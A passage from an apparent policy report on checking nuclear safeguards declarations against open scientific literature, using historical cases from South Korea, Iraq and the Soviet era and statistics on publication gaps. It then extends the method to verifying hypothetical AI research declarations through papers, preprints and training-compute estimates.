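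South Korea left this experiment out of the declaration it submitted in August 2004. It provided the information on 21 October, after an IAEA enquiry based on open source information. The agency does not identify the source, which may not have been a paper. Sampling would have been a poor way to find the experiment, because dust from uranium at 0.72% is almost identical to dust from natural uranium. Without the open source information, the IAEA might never have known to ask. Even with it, South Korea's answer came 23 years after the experiment ended.

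### Samples exposed the plutonium experiment

The plutonium case began in November 1997, when the IAEA found two particles of slightly irradiated depleted uranium with plutonium in samples from hot cells at a research reactor in Seoul. The particles did not match anything South Korea had declared. Routine sampling of hot cells was still fairly new, so the agency treated the result with caution. When it raised the matter in December 1999, South Korea did not acknowledge any plutonium separation. A second set of samples confirmed the finding in October 2003, and South Korea admitted the plutonium experiment on 31 March 2004.

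In 1981, South Korean scientists irradiated a small fuel assembly containing 2.5 kg of depleted uranium, and they dissolved it in April and May 1982. The assembly held about 0.7 g of plutonium, and South Korea estimated that less than 40 mg of it ended up in the solution. In 1983, South Korea falsely reported the assembly to the IAEA as discarded and never irradiated.

South Korean officials told the IAEA that no operating records or technical reports of the separation remained. If nobody had published it either, no literature search could have found it. A sudden lack of papers can be a clue, as a Soviet physicist realised in 1942 when American work on nuclear fission disappeared from the journals. But one small experiment would hardly leave a noticeable gap.

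### Laser papers were public, but a declaration revealed the enrichment

In 2000 KAERI scientists enriched uranium with lasers. The method vaporises uranium metal and uses lasers tuned to remove an electron from uranium-235 atoms but not from uranium-238 atoms. An electric field then pulls the charged atoms onto a plate. The scientists started with 3.5 kg of natural uranium metal and produced about 200 mg of uranium with an average enrichment of about 10% and a maximum of 77%.

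The IAEA asked to visit KAERI's laser centre in December 2002 and April 2003, and South Korea refused both times. South Korea's Additional Protocol came into force in February 2004. In March the government let inspectors into the centre but did not allow them to take samples until it had submitted its declaration, and it still maintained that its laser enrichment research used no nuclear material. On 23 August it declared the experiments, saying it had learned of them only in June.

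Much related research was already public. In *The South Korean Laser Isotope Separation Experience*, Gorwitz (2004) found open papers on the spectroscopy of uranium vapour going back to the early 1990s. Spectroscopy measures which colours of light an atom absorbs, information needed to tune a laser to a particular isotope. The Institute for Science and International Security's *South Korean Laser Isotope Separation Work* (2004) lists reports, conference papers, articles and patents, with the earliest patent dating from 1998. Many of the papers concern ytterbium, samarium and gadolinium, metals with industrial, medical or reactor uses.

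A 1994 article on that list is titled "Optogalvanic Spectroscopy of U, Th, and Rb Using Diode Lasers". A search for the word "uranium" in titles would have missed it. An analyst who found it could have used it to question South Korea's later statement that its laser enrichment research used no nuclear material. The article would not have disproved that statement, because South Korea could have replied that measuring uranium's spectrum was separate from enriching it, or that the scientists had used a commercial lamp containing a trace of uranium.

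The papers also showed that KAERI had the necessary skills. Gorwitz quotes Jeffrey Eerkens, a specialist in laser separation, who thought that a group able to enrich ytterbium could do the same with uranium. An analyst could have concluded that KAERI could enrich uranium, but not that it had done so in early 2000. Only about 14 of its scientists took part in the uranium laser work, and according to South Korea, only KAERI's president had authorised it.

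Both bibliographies date from October 2004, after the news broke. The only reason the IAEA gives for the requests that were refused is that it wanted to confirm what the laser centre was doing. Papers may have drawn its attention to the centre, but its report does not establish that.

The duty to declare probably did more to reveal the research than any literature search. To prepare its first declaration, the government had to find out what its laboratories had done. It also knew that inspectors could take samples at the laser centre afterwards, so a false entry would have been risky.

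The August declaration still did not cover all of South Korea's uranium conversion work. In the 1980s the country had made about 154 kg of natural uranium metal, some of which went into the laser experiments. The IAEA discovered part of this conversion work only through its inspections.

### What was visible in Iraq before 1991

Iraq's undeclared programme was far larger than anything in Egypt or South Korea, and parts of it were visible before the 1991 Gulf War. Israel had bombed Iraq's French-built Osirak reactor in 1981, so Iraq was already under suspicion. In March 1990, British customs officers at Heathrow intercepted electrical capacitors bound for Iraq that could have helped detonate a nuclear weapon. The seizure, which newspapers covered widely, was good evidence that Iraq was interested in weapons, but it did not show where or how Iraq was enriching uranium.

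Iraq's largest enrichment effort used calutrons, machines that send charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field, which bends the lighter isotope's path slightly more. The United States used calutrons during the Second World War but later largely abandoned them for enriching uranium because other methods were more efficient. It also declassified much of the technical information. Few people expected another country to revive the method. Inspectors obtained clear evidence of Iraq's effort in June 1991, when they photographed trucks carrying calutron equipment away from a site near Fallujah.

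Iraqi papers on magnets or on ion sources, the devices that produce a calutron's beam, would not by themselves have revealed a calutron programme. Physicists also build ion sources for ordinary accelerators. The Gorwitz bibliography includes several Egyptian papers on ion sources from 1987, yet the failures the IAEA reported in Egypt did not include a calutron programme. An analyst in 1989 who treated such papers as a warning about Iraq would have had to treat them as a warning about Egypt too.

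### What North Korea's joint papers can show

Research from even a very closed country can appear in foreign journals, because its scientists' partners abroad want to publish. In *North Korea's International Scientific Collaborations* (2018), Joshua Pollack and Scott LaFoy of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies looked for papers that North Koreans had written with foreign scientists. They identified at least 100 that were potentially significant for dual-use technology, weapons of mass destruction or other military purposes. Chinese institutions were the most frequent partners.

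Their study is useful for finding transfers of knowledge, which also matter for sanctions because the UN Security Council told states in 2016 to suspend most scientific cooperation with North Korea. But it did not test a declaration. North Korea had announced its withdrawal from the NPT in 2003 and expelled the IAEA's inspectors in 2009, so there was no current declaration to compare with the papers. "Potentially significant" is also a much weaker finding than a mismatch with a declaration.

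South Korea's laser research also had traceable links abroad. Gorwitz describes work on copper vapour lasers at the University of New Mexico in the 1980s, partly funded by Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory. One of the researchers later returned to the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute (KAERI). Russian scientists at the General Physics Institute in Moscow helped with the separation of metals other than uranium. An analyst who mapped these links would have seen where some of KAERI's expertise came from, but would not have learned of the experiments in 2000, which KAERI carried out with uranium it had produced in South Korea.

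### Comparing the cases

| Undeclared work | What was public beforehand | What brought it to light | Delay | Was the state hiding it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt, uranium and thorium work | Papers on some of it | Questions based on papers by officials | 22 years after the first inventory | No policy of concealment established |
| South Korea, chemical enrichment | An unidentified open source | A question based on that source | 23 years after the work ended | Not established |
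| South Korea, plutonium separation | No known paper on it | Environmental samples | 15 years to the first particles, 22 to the admission | A false report in 1983 and no admission in 1999; intent unclear |
| South Korea, laser enrichment | Papers on related research | South Korea's declaration | Four years | Refused visits and an incorrect statement; government denied knowing |
| Iraq, calutrons | General signs of interest in weapons | Inspections after a war | About a decade after the programme began | Yes |

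South Korea's government said that its scientists carried out the experiments without its knowledge or authorisation. Goldschmidt saw no grounds to conclude that either Egypt or South Korea had a policy of concealment, but thought that some of South Korea's early actions could look like attempts to hide past failures. That is a fair reading of the refused visits, but officials may also have defended the laser centre because they believed what its scientists had told them.

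The delays are discouraging, but they partly reflect how the IAEA worked before its reforms of the 1990s. A search today would be much faster. But the Egyptian case took until 2004, about a decade after the agency began its database of open sources, even though some of the papers had appeared in ordinary scientific journals.

### Why known cases make the method look better than it is

Open sources led to two of the four discoveries in the table, those in Egypt and South Korea. The table can include only work that was discovered, so it doesn't show what share of all undeclared work open sources reveal.

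A constructed example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose that several countries have 20 undeclared projects between them. Scientists have published something about eight of these and nothing about the other 12. Analysts notice half of the published projects, while samples and admissions expose two of the unpublished ones:

- Known cases: 4 + 2 = 6
- Share of known cases found through publications: 4 ÷ 6 = 67%
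- Share of all undeclared projects found through publications: 4 ÷ 20 = 20%

A historian who studied the six known cases would think the method worked two times out of three. The historian would miss the 14 unknown projects, including four that analysts could have found in print.

The states in the known cases were also unusually easy to investigate. Egyptian officials published papers about the work under their own names, and both governments cooperated once the questions became serious. Egypt is therefore good evidence that publications can expose careless or confused reporting, but much weaker evidence that they can expose a well-run secret programme.

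Hindsight also hides how often this method would raise false alarms. Once South Korea had admitted to laser enrichment, it was easy to see why its papers on ytterbium mattered. But laboratories in other countries have published similar papers, and an analyst who flagged each one might have been wrong nearly every time. A fair test would run the same search on countries with no undeclared nuclear work and count the alarms.

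The public cases may also leave out many small successes, which would bias the record in the other direction. The IAEA may use a paper to find a missing entry, receive a correction and never mention it in public. Its full annual safeguards report goes only to member states, and Goldschmidt complained that even they had to wait for the later findings from Egypt. To calculate a success rate, the IAEA would have to count every question it had based on a publication, including those that found nothing, and someone would still have to estimate how many projects it had missed.

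## Reading silence, secrecy and false information

States with the most to hide tend to publish the least, and better search terms don't solve this. But their scientists have often published before, and an analyst who knows how much they used to publish may notice when they stop.

### How Flerov noticed the American silence

In 1940 Georgy Flerov, a nuclear physicist in Leningrad, and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium nuclei occasionally split without a neutron hitting them. They announced the discovery in the American journal *Physical Review*, but no American responded. JF Ptak Science Books, a bookseller's website, quotes Igor Golovin, who worked on the Soviet bomb project, as later saying that the lack of response helped convince the Soviets that the Americans were developing a bomb.

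After Germany invaded in 1941, most Soviet physicists moved to war work, and Flerov trained as an air force engineer. When he looked through American journals, he found no new papers on nuclear physics. He concluded that the United States had a secret project, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet one, according to The New York Review of Books, in a review of a book by the historian David Holloway.

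Flerov was right, and the silence was deliberate. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* describes how American physicists arranged it. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, first tried in early 1939, but Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris doubted that everyone else would keep quiet and published anyway. In June 1940, as France was falling, Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin persuaded journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. His committee, working without the government, let the harmless ones through and withheld the others.

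The inference worked because fission had been such an active field. In February 1939 Enrico Fermi thought that every nuclear physics laboratory was trying to understand it. Journals also published quickly. Joliot's group sent a report to *Nature* on 7 April 1939, and it appeared on 22 April. Anyone who followed the subject could list the people they expected to publish, such as Fermi and Szilard in New York, Louis Turner at Princeton, and Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley. These groups were rivals, so if one had lost interest, the others would have carried on. They would not all have stopped without a common cause.

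War was one possible common cause of the silence. Soviet work on nuclear physics had also stopped, so an American who read Soviet journals in the same way in mid-1942 might have inferred a bomb project that didn't yet exist. *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory* (Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina, 2025) reports that the Soviet leadership ordered uranium research to resume only on 28 September 1942. Flerov's inference was safer because the American papers had stopped appearing well before the United States entered the war in December 1941.

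Popular accounts overstate how complete the silence was. Linda Hall Library writes that Germany had also published nothing on fission for two years, but a bibliography from JF Ptak Science Books (2015) lists German papers on uranium fission from as late as 1943. Historians also disagree about when the gap began. Dyakov and Gurevich (2013), in *Участие в атомном проекте СССР*, a history of Flerov's institute, write that open papers on uranium disappeared in mid-1940, while Kovalchuk and colleagues date the disappearance to the end of that year.

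Soviet intelligence had an earlier warning than Flerov's letter, because by October 1941 it had the text of a British report on the military use of atomic energy, as Dyakov and Gurevich note. It is unclear whether Stalin ever saw the letter, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov*. The missing papers could suggest that a project existed, but not what the Americans had learned.

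The most valuable secret of that period left no visible gap in the literature. In spring 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, so graphite could be used to build a reactor. Fermi reluctantly agreed to withhold the measurement while other work on fission was still being published. German scientists later measured carbon's absorption wrongly, gave up on it and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart thinks that publishing the result might conceivably have changed the course of the war. A state that withholds one result and lets its scientists publish everything else is much harder to catch than one that stops all publication in a field.

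### How often authors fall silent by chance

To use Flerov's method today, an analyst would work out how much each author and group normally publishes on a subject, look for several that stop at about the same time, and then look for ordinary explanations. The first difficulty is that authors often publish nothing for a year for no particular reason.

Suppose an author's papers come out at random, so that one paper doesn't affect the timing of the next. The number published each year then follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of a year with no papers is *e*^(−*m*), where *m* is the author's yearly average. For an average of four papers, that chance is about 1.8%.

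| Average papers a year | Chance of a blank year | Expected blank, out of 500 authors | Expected blank two years running |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.8% | 184 | 68 |
| 2 | 13.5% | 68 | 9 |
| 4 | 1.8% | 9 | 0.2 |

Even among productive authors, about nine in 500 would publish nothing in a given year by chance. For authors who average one paper a year, a blank year means almost nothing. Waiting for a second blank year removes most of the chance cases among productive authors but delays the analyst by a year.

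Real output is less even than this. A group may publish ten papers at the end of a project and then spend a year building equipment. The Poisson distribution assumes that the variance of the yearly counts equals their average, here four. If the variance were 12, the chance of a blank year under the negative binomial distribution, a common model for uneven counts, would be 11%, and about 56 of the 500 authors would publish nothing that year by chance. An analyst should therefore measure how much authors' output varied in past years before deciding that a gap is unusual.

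Authors also fall silent for ordinary reasons. Suppose three of the 500 have joined a covert project and 25 others have retired, changed jobs or lost their funding. With the Poisson figure, about nine of the remaining 472 have a blank year by chance. That makes 37 silent authors, 34 of whom have nothing to do with the project.

The three covert authors probably work together, so it makes sense to look for groups that stop publishing at the same time. When calculating the odds that a group's silence is chance, the analyst should count each paper once, however many authors it has. If five engineers each average four papers a year on their own, they produce about 20 in total, and the chance that all five have a blank year is about two in a billion. If the five sign every paper together and average four a year, the chance is 1.8%, the same as for one engineer.

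A group may also publish less without stopping entirely. If it normally publishes eight papers a year, it has about a 1.4% chance of publishing two or fewer in a given year by luck alone. Someone watching 200 such groups would see about three of these drops a year.

### Ruling out the ordinary explanations

Suppose the rotor group in Velin published eight papers a year through 2027 and none in 2028. Under a Poisson model, the probability of that is about 0.03%, so luck is a poor explanation, but there are many others. The institute's website may show that the head of the group has retired. The engineers may be publishing from a new address, or on wind turbines. Estmark's grant database may show that the ministry's funding ended. The analyst's publication database may have dropped a journal the group often used, in which case other authors in that journal will seem to disappear too.

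It also helps to look at unrelated subjects. If Estmark's botanists have also stopped publishing, the cause is probably a national policy or a crisis. Bukharin and Karpyuk's *Academic science and secrecy in the late Stalin period* describes how the Soviet Union imposed secrecy in every branch of science from 1947. A foreign analyst who looked only at physics could have mistaken this general policy for a sign of a particular project.

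The declaration may explain the gap. Estmark declared that the rotor project would end in December 2026, so a lull in papers in 2028 would be roughly expected, even with the usual delay before publication. If the institute was still advertising tenders for rotor tubes in 2028, those tenders would be a much better basis for a question than the missing papers.

States don't promise the IAEA that their scientists will publish, so a gap in publications doesn't contradict a declaration, and neither does a secrecy order on a patent. The IAEA would have little to put in a letter to Estmark, but it can use the gap to decide where to look for other evidence, such as purchases or satellite images. AI companies that stop publishing to protect their products would raise the same suspicion.

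The method also needs an earlier publication record for comparison. Engineers who join a secret project straight from university leave no gap, nor does a field that was secret from the start. Governments can also hide a gap by letting their scientists keep publishing on harmless subjects, so the analyst needs a separate baseline for each subject an author works on.

Withheld papers sometimes appear years later. According to APS News (2024), Breit expected to publish his committee's papers eventually, with their original dates, and in 1946 the US Army asked for help in releasing wartime research. In the Soviet Union, Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton published the first part of a review on uranium fission in 1941. They submitted the second part that year, with a correct estimate of the critical mass (the amount of material needed for a chain reaction), but it wasn't published until 1983.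 A batch of papers with old submission dates is good evidence of past secrecy, though it may appear decades too late to help check a declaration.

### Mistakes, boasts and fabricated papers

Published information can also mislead an analyst. In *Understanding the New Challenges of Mis- and Disinformation*, a talk at the IAEA for nuclear regulators, Piotukh (2023) distinguishes disinformation, which is spread to cause harm or make a profit, from misinformation, which involves no malicious intent. An analyst who finds a false claim seldom knows at first which it is.

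An honest mistake can have large effects. In March 1939 an American news service wrongly reported that a laboratory in Washington had already seen the neutrons that Joliot's group had just discovered. The laboratory had seen a different kind, which came out seconds after fission and could not sustain a chain reaction. The French thought the important facts were already leaking out in America, which was one of their reasons for rejecting Szilard's plan.

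Exaggeration is probably more common in research. If the Velin institute wanted a bigger budget, it might announce a "centrifuge cascade" when it had built one rotor. Anyone who believed the announcement would think Estmark had made a false declaration. The methods section of a paper and the institute's purchases are usually more reliable than an announcement, because a cascade needs many rotors, motors and power supplies, which someone has to buy.

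Fabricated papers used to take some skill to write. A language model can now draft a plausible article on rotor vibration, with invented measurements, in minutes. This could harm a declaration check in several ways:

- Someone hostile to Estmark could post a preprint under the Velin institute's name that describes tests with uranium gas.
- Estmark could publish filler papers under its engineers' names, so that their output looked normal after they had moved to secret work.
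- Companies that sell authorship could fill the databases with papers about experiments that never took place.

Software that detects machine-written text would not solve the problem of fabricated papers, because an honest engineer in Velin may use a language model to write better English, and a forger can rewrite a fake by hand. The analyst needs to know whether the work took place. The analyst can check whether the listed authors confirm that they wrote the paper, whether its references exist and whether the laboratory owns the equipment. A specialist can also check whether the measurements are physically possible. Honest use of language models also complicates the silence calculation, because if everyone writes faster than in 2022, a publication baseline from that year is too low.

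Checking a claim against other sources works only if the sources are independent. Ten news reports about the same planted preprint, for example, count as one source. Suppose each of three documents has a 10% chance of being false. The chance that all three are false is 0.1% if they are independent, but still 10% if two of them repeat the first.

Open Nuclear Network, a group that studies nuclear risks using open sources, has tried to prepare analysts for false information. In *Combating Nuclear Misinformation and Disinformation*, a paper for the IAEA's safeguards symposium, Fowler, Bergner and Nitisa (2022) warn that such information could undermine the analysis of open sources, including scientific literature. They argue that analysts need a technical understanding of the risk and tools to counter it. They propose drawing on systematic approaches that governments and organisations already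 use, together with software for judging whether a source is credible.

Open Nuclear Network's *Code Of Ethics* (2020) gives some of the most practical advice. The network's analysts commit to using primary sources where possible, never assuming that data are free of error, and testing hypotheses in a structured way. Colleagues review each analysis before publication, and where appropriate a "red team" tries to prove it wrong. For the Velin preprint, a red team might argue that a rival state wrote it and ask what evidence would rule that out. These checks take time, and a competent forgery may still pass them. CSIS's *Challenges and Solutions for Combating Nuclear Mis- and Disinformation* also warns that there is no single solution.

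The IAEA has an advantage over outside groups because it can compare a suspicious paper with inspection reports and environmental samples. Barletta and colleagues wrote that the agency also requires independent corroboration of information from third parties. A fake paper about uranium gas might lead to a visit, but clean samples and an empty room would be strong evidence against the paper's claims.

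### Does monitoring drive research out of print?

If scientists know that inspectors read their papers, some may publish less. The history of fission suggests that most would need a stronger reason. In 1939, physicists who feared a Nazi bomb still found it very hard to stop publishing. Joliot's group worried that rivals would overtake them and that they would lose funding. Szilard later told a government committee that physicists who had not yet made a name should be compensated for staying silent, perhaps with a higher salary. These incentives to publish are much stronger than the deterrent effect of a possible question from the IAEA.

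Governments may react differently, by reviewing papers before publication. Any state with something to hide could see the value of this once Egypt had faced questions about its scientists' papers. Monitoring therefore probably makes the few laboratories that matter most harder to detect, while honest ones keep publishing, perhaps with vaguer descriptions of their equipment.

Researchers could test for a general effect by comparing subjects that states must declare with similar subjects that they don't have to declare, before and after an Additional Protocol comes into force. A single country would seldom publish enough papers for this test. If it published 100 relevant papers a year, random variation alone would often move the total by ten or more, so a fall to 80 would be weak evidence at best. Across 20 such countries, a fall from 2,000 to 1,600 would be far too large to explain by chance.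 Comparing subjects would help to exclude other causes, such as an overall cut in research budgets.

Analysts can also reduce the incentive to hide research. If a laboratory gets into trouble only when it publishes, its director is safest publishing nothing. The director has less reason to withhold papers if the IAEA treats an omission revealed by an open paper as a routine matter that must be corrected, and reserves suspicion for false answers.

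### Protecting people whom analysts name by mistake

Of the 37 silent authors in the earlier example, 34 have no connection to the covert project. An analyst who published all 37 names would expose those 34 to suspicion from employers, border officials and perhaps foreign intelligence services. Similar mistakes have already hurt people. According to Scientific American, amateur investigators blamed innocent people for the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, and errors by open source researchers during the war in Ukraine led to the online exposure of an innocent man's identity and address.

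A correct identification can also be dangerous. Suppose an engineer in Velin publishes an article describing a test hall that the ministry failed to declare. When the IAEA asks about the hall, an embarrassed official may punish the engineer. The IAEA can limit its question to the place and the equipment, but Estmark will still easily find the article.

The case for scrutiny is still strong. Scientists choose to publish, and reading their papers is much less intrusive than inspecting their laboratories or intercepting their email. Egypt's undeclared work was partly in print for years before the IAEA asked about it, and more outside readers might have shortened the delay. Open Nuclear Network points out that independent analysts now have capabilities that only governments had until recently. They can check official accusations as well as denials, which protects states and scientists from false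 charges.

The network's code is meant to limit the harm. Under it, analysts should respect people's reasonable expectation of privacy, remove personal details where they can, and keep the original files secure in case someone challenges the findings. They must never ask for information that could put a person in danger. They should correct errors promptly and prominently. Legal access to information does not by itself justify publishing it. An analyst following the code would probably publish the number of silent authors and their subject, but not their names.

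Analysts may also hold back a finding because publishing it could help someone design a weapon. Open Nuclear Network's *Ethics in the Age of OSINT Innocence* describes how one of the network's analysts measured what appeared to be a warhead in published images, then decided for this reason not to release the measurements. It also describes the worry that publication would lend credibility to a propaganda campaign. Someone who collected every useful detail from Velin's papers to prove that Estmark could build a centrifuge would face a similar problem, even though each detail was already public.

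*Navigating Ethical Dilemmas in Open Source Information Analysis* (Laderman, Xu and colleagues, 2022) proposes a code for both non-governmental groups and verification organisations, with a method for making difficult decisions. The Stanley Center, a US policy organisation that helped to write the proposal, says in its *Nuclear Weapons Update December 2022* (2022) that each organisation can adapt it to its own circumstances. The Center's *Feeling the Burden* (2022) reports that analysts often feel uneasy about what they publish, discuss it quietly if at all, and want more training.

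The Stanley Center's *OSINT Ethics Workbook* (2022) sets out five steps: identify the dilemma, get the facts, weigh the options, test the decision on colleagues or in an imagined case, and act and learn from the result. An independent analyst who suspects the Velin group might begin by checking whether two engineers with the same name have been confused. The options would include publishing, telling the IAEA privately, asking the institute for an explanation, or waiting. Asking first is fairest to the engineers, but it could give a guilty institute time to remove evidence. Telling the IAEA privately avoids both accusing the engineers in public and alerting the institute, though the public may never learn whether anyone followed up.

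Codes like these depend on the people who adopt them. Open Nuclear Network describes its code as a guide, not a set of rules, and its director makes the final decision on publication when an ethical dilemma arises. The code doesn't give a named scientist the right to see an accusation or reply to it before publication. A verification agency that routinely used authors' names would need stronger protections, such as a second analyst to confirm each identity, a limit on how long it keeps the names of people it has cleared, and a way for scientists to have mistakes corrected.

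## Testing an AI declaration against papers, preprints and patents

If an AI agreement came into force and Norvale Laboratory declared its work on cheaper training, an analyst could look up its papers much as the IAEA might look up the Velin institute's. The search would find only what Norvale had chosen to publish, and the leading AI companies publish less about their methods than they once did. Outsiders don't know what share of these companies' research is published, because they can't count the projects that never led to a paper.

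### How much frontier research reaches print

When OpenAI was founded in 2015, it said it would encourage its researchers to publish code and would share any patents with the world, according to *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025). It released its first language model, GPT-1, openly. Semafor's *Tech companies go dark about AI advances* reported that by early 2024, top AI firms were asking employees to keep their accomplishments secret and in some cases to stop publishing papers.

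The best documented change is at Google DeepMind. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing seven current and former scientists, reported that DeepMind had tightened its rules on publishing research, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) summarises the report, saying the new rules included a six-month embargo on certain papers and required several approvals before publication. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* says some papers are never published, including papers with sensitive information about Google's Gemini models and papers that compare Gemini unfavourably with its rivals.

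DeepMind responded that it still publishes hundreds of papers a year, according to *Shifting Tides*, a joshuaberkowitz.us blog post on the same report. Both accounts can be true. An analyst who counted DeepMind's papers might see no drop even if the company were holding back most of its work on commercially important methods, so a silence baseline for the whole company would be of little use here.

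Developers are also disclosing less about the models themselves. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey by the Stanford University AI institute HAI, uses the research group Epoch AI's list of notable models. Of the 95 models listed for 2025, 87 came from industry alone, and 80 were released without their training code. The table gives the number of notable models from six leading developers, with some evidence of how open each developer is.

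| Developer | Notable models, 2025 | Evidence on openness |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 19 | Withholds model size, dataset size and training time for some of its largest models |
| Google | 12 | Withholds the same details; DeepMind delays or blocks some papers |
| Alibaba | 11 | Publishes weights and technical reports for many Qwen models, but not weights for Qwen3-Max |
| Anthropic | 7 | Withholds the same details as OpenAI; publishes some research in detail |
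| DeepSeek | 4 | Publishes weights and detailed technical reports |
| Meta | 3 | Has a reputation among AI researchers for an open source culture |

The Chinese companies in the table disclose more about training than the American ones. Stanford HAI can't fully compare computing power in the two countries because American developers have not reported it for their recent models. China also leads in the number of AI papers and in citations, and it had 41 of the 100 most-cited papers in 2024, up from 33 in 2021. These national totals include universities, so they are a poor guide to what any one company publishes. Openness is also a business decision that a company can reverse, and an agreement might give it a reason to disclose less.

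Some AI researchers expect more secrecy. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) asked interviewees whether companies would release models capable of doing AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep such models internal and a fifth expected a public release. Some interviewees thought commercial pressure, leaks and a culture of boasting would counteract secrecy. Companies already hold back some models. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (November 2026), Mills reported that some staff feared unreleased models were too dangerous to release. Research that depends on an unreleased model is hard to publish in full without revealing that the model exists.

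### Papers, system cards and blog posts

Companies describe their research in several kinds of document. A methods paper explains how researchers did something, ideally in enough detail for others to repeat it. A system card accompanies a new model and covers its abilities, safety tests and known risks, but usually includes little about how the company trained it. A research blog post announces a result in plainer language and may link to a paper or replace one.

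The methods paper is the most useful document for checking a declaration of training research. A system card mainly helps to show that a model exists and roughly when the company finished it. But an analyst who collected only papers would miss a lot. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) analysed 424 web articles and 180 machine-readable publications that OpenAI produced from 2015 to 2025. About 70% of these documents were web articles, though not all of them concern research.

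Some results appear first on social media. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used a tweet to announce a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra. Hammersley (2026), in *Frontier models, transparency and trust; a new golden age in research…for some?*, notes how unusual it was to do this without a preprint, and a search of Scopus at the time would not have found the result.

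Blog posts can also reveal internal work in passing. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes progress on a question related to the Riemann hypothesis. For someone checking a declaration of AI research, the useful detail is that the result came from "an unreleased research version of Claude". If an agreement required companies to declare new models in development, an analyst could ask which entry covered that model.

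Reports by outside evaluators, who test models for companies, may not be fully independent. Stan (2026) reports in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* that Anthropic and OpenAI have sought significant control over what evaluators can publish, out of concern for trade secrets. If a company can remove passages from an evaluator's report, an analyst can infer very little from the fact that the report doesn't mention a project.

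### What an analyst can extract from an AI paper

Most AI papers report experiments, which need hardware and data. At five leading AI conferences, 94% of the papers in 2024 were empirical, according to *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026). A full methods paper can therefore help with several parts of a declaration:

| Part of the paper | What it can help to check | Common problem |
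|---|---|---|
| Authors and affiliations | Organisation, place and staff | The address may be a head office |
| Funding note | Links to a government or another company | A company that pays for its own work has nobody to thank |
| Hardware and training time | The scale of the work | Many companies leave it out |
| Datasets | The subject, and any partner who supplied data | "Internal data" could mean almost anything |
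| Mentions of unpublished work | Other projects that may need an entry | A passing mention seldom gives a date or a purpose |

Developers disclose hardware inconsistently. *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem* (2025) found that the shares of new models with a published training time, hardware type or parameter count each peaked in 2020 and then fell. By 2024, developers were publishing the parameter count (how many numbers a model learns in training, a measure of its size) for about 60% of new models.

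When a developer gives the figures, they can be informative. DeepSeek's December 2024 report on its V3 model lists 2.788 million chip-hours on a cluster of 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, or about 57 days if every chip ran throughout. DeepSeek says the total excludes earlier research and small experiments, so an analyst learns that this work took place but not how much of it there was.

An analyst can also estimate the total computation in a training run:

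operations = number of chips × operations per second per chip at full speed × share of full speed achieved × seconds

Say Norvale reports training on 512 chips for 20 days, and each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second. Training runs seldom reach even half of full speed, so the analyst assumes 40%. The result is about 3.5 × 10²³ operations. At 25% it would be 2.2 × 10²³, and at 50% it would be 4.4 × 10²³. If the agreement set a limit of 10²⁴ operations, Norvale would be below it at any of these rates. If the limit were 3 × 10²³, the analyst would have to ask for the real figure.

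Epoch AI has ways to estimate a model's training computation without knowing the number of chips. It sometimes counts the operations from the model's design, and it can also infer a rough figure by comparing the model's test scores with those of models whose training computation it knows. The second method would work badly for Norvale, because a laboratory that has found a way to train the same model with less computation will seem to have used more than it did.

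### Preprints are quick, but company authorship hides people

AI researchers usually post a preprint before, or instead of, sending a paper to a journal. DeepSeek posted its paper on the R1 reasoning model in January 2025, and *Nature* published the peer-reviewed version in September, so an analyst who waited for the journal would have lost eight months. The journal version came with details that the preprint lacked, including an estimate of the training cost. Preprint servers keep each dated version, so an analyst can see what each revision added or removed.

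A company controls most of the delay before a preprint appears. After a six-month embargo at DeepMind, a preprint can appear within days, whereas the engineer in Velin in the nuclear example had to wait more than a year for the journal article. So if a company wants its work to be public, an analyst checking last year's AI declaration will probably have the papers in time. But nobody has to review a preprint before it appears, so exaggerated claims and forgeries are easier to post.

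Matching names is in some ways harder in AI research than in nuclear research. Preprint records often leave out affiliations, so software has to read them from the paper. Many AI researchers have Chinese names, and names written with different characters often have the same spelling in the Latin alphabet.

Long author lists cause another problem, because software that links every pair of co-authors draws *k*(*k* − 1) ÷ 2 lines for a paper with *k* authors. A paper by two people adds one line. DeepSeek-V3, with 199 contributors, adds 19,701, and Gemini 1.5, with 1,135 names, adds 643,545, though most of the linked pairs have probably never worked together. One simple correction is to weight each line by 1 ÷ (*k* − 1), so that each author's lines from one paper add up to 1. A paper by Sandor and Imre alone would then add 1,134 times as much weight to the line between them as a paper that listed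 them both among as many authors as Gemini 1.5.

Some papers name no individual authors. If a paper lists only "Norvale Laboratory" as its author, it supports the organisation field in the laboratory's declaration but not the staff field. This may become more common as AI systems do more of the research. Scher expects them to be doing a substantial share of AI research, and perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect. The "responsible staff" in a declaration might then be the people who start a system and read its results, and papers might not list them as authors.

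### Mapping AI research and measuring the errors

Several groups have tried to map all AI research. *Tracking developments in artificial intelligence research* used a search strategy to count papers by country and organisation and to trace international co-authorship and sponsors. An analyst needs roughly this information, although the study's aim was to identify national trends.

In 2020, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology trained software on preprints from arXiv, where authors choose subject labels for their own papers, and used it to predict those labels for papers in larger databases. For AI subjects taken together, they reported a precision of 83% and a recall of 85%.

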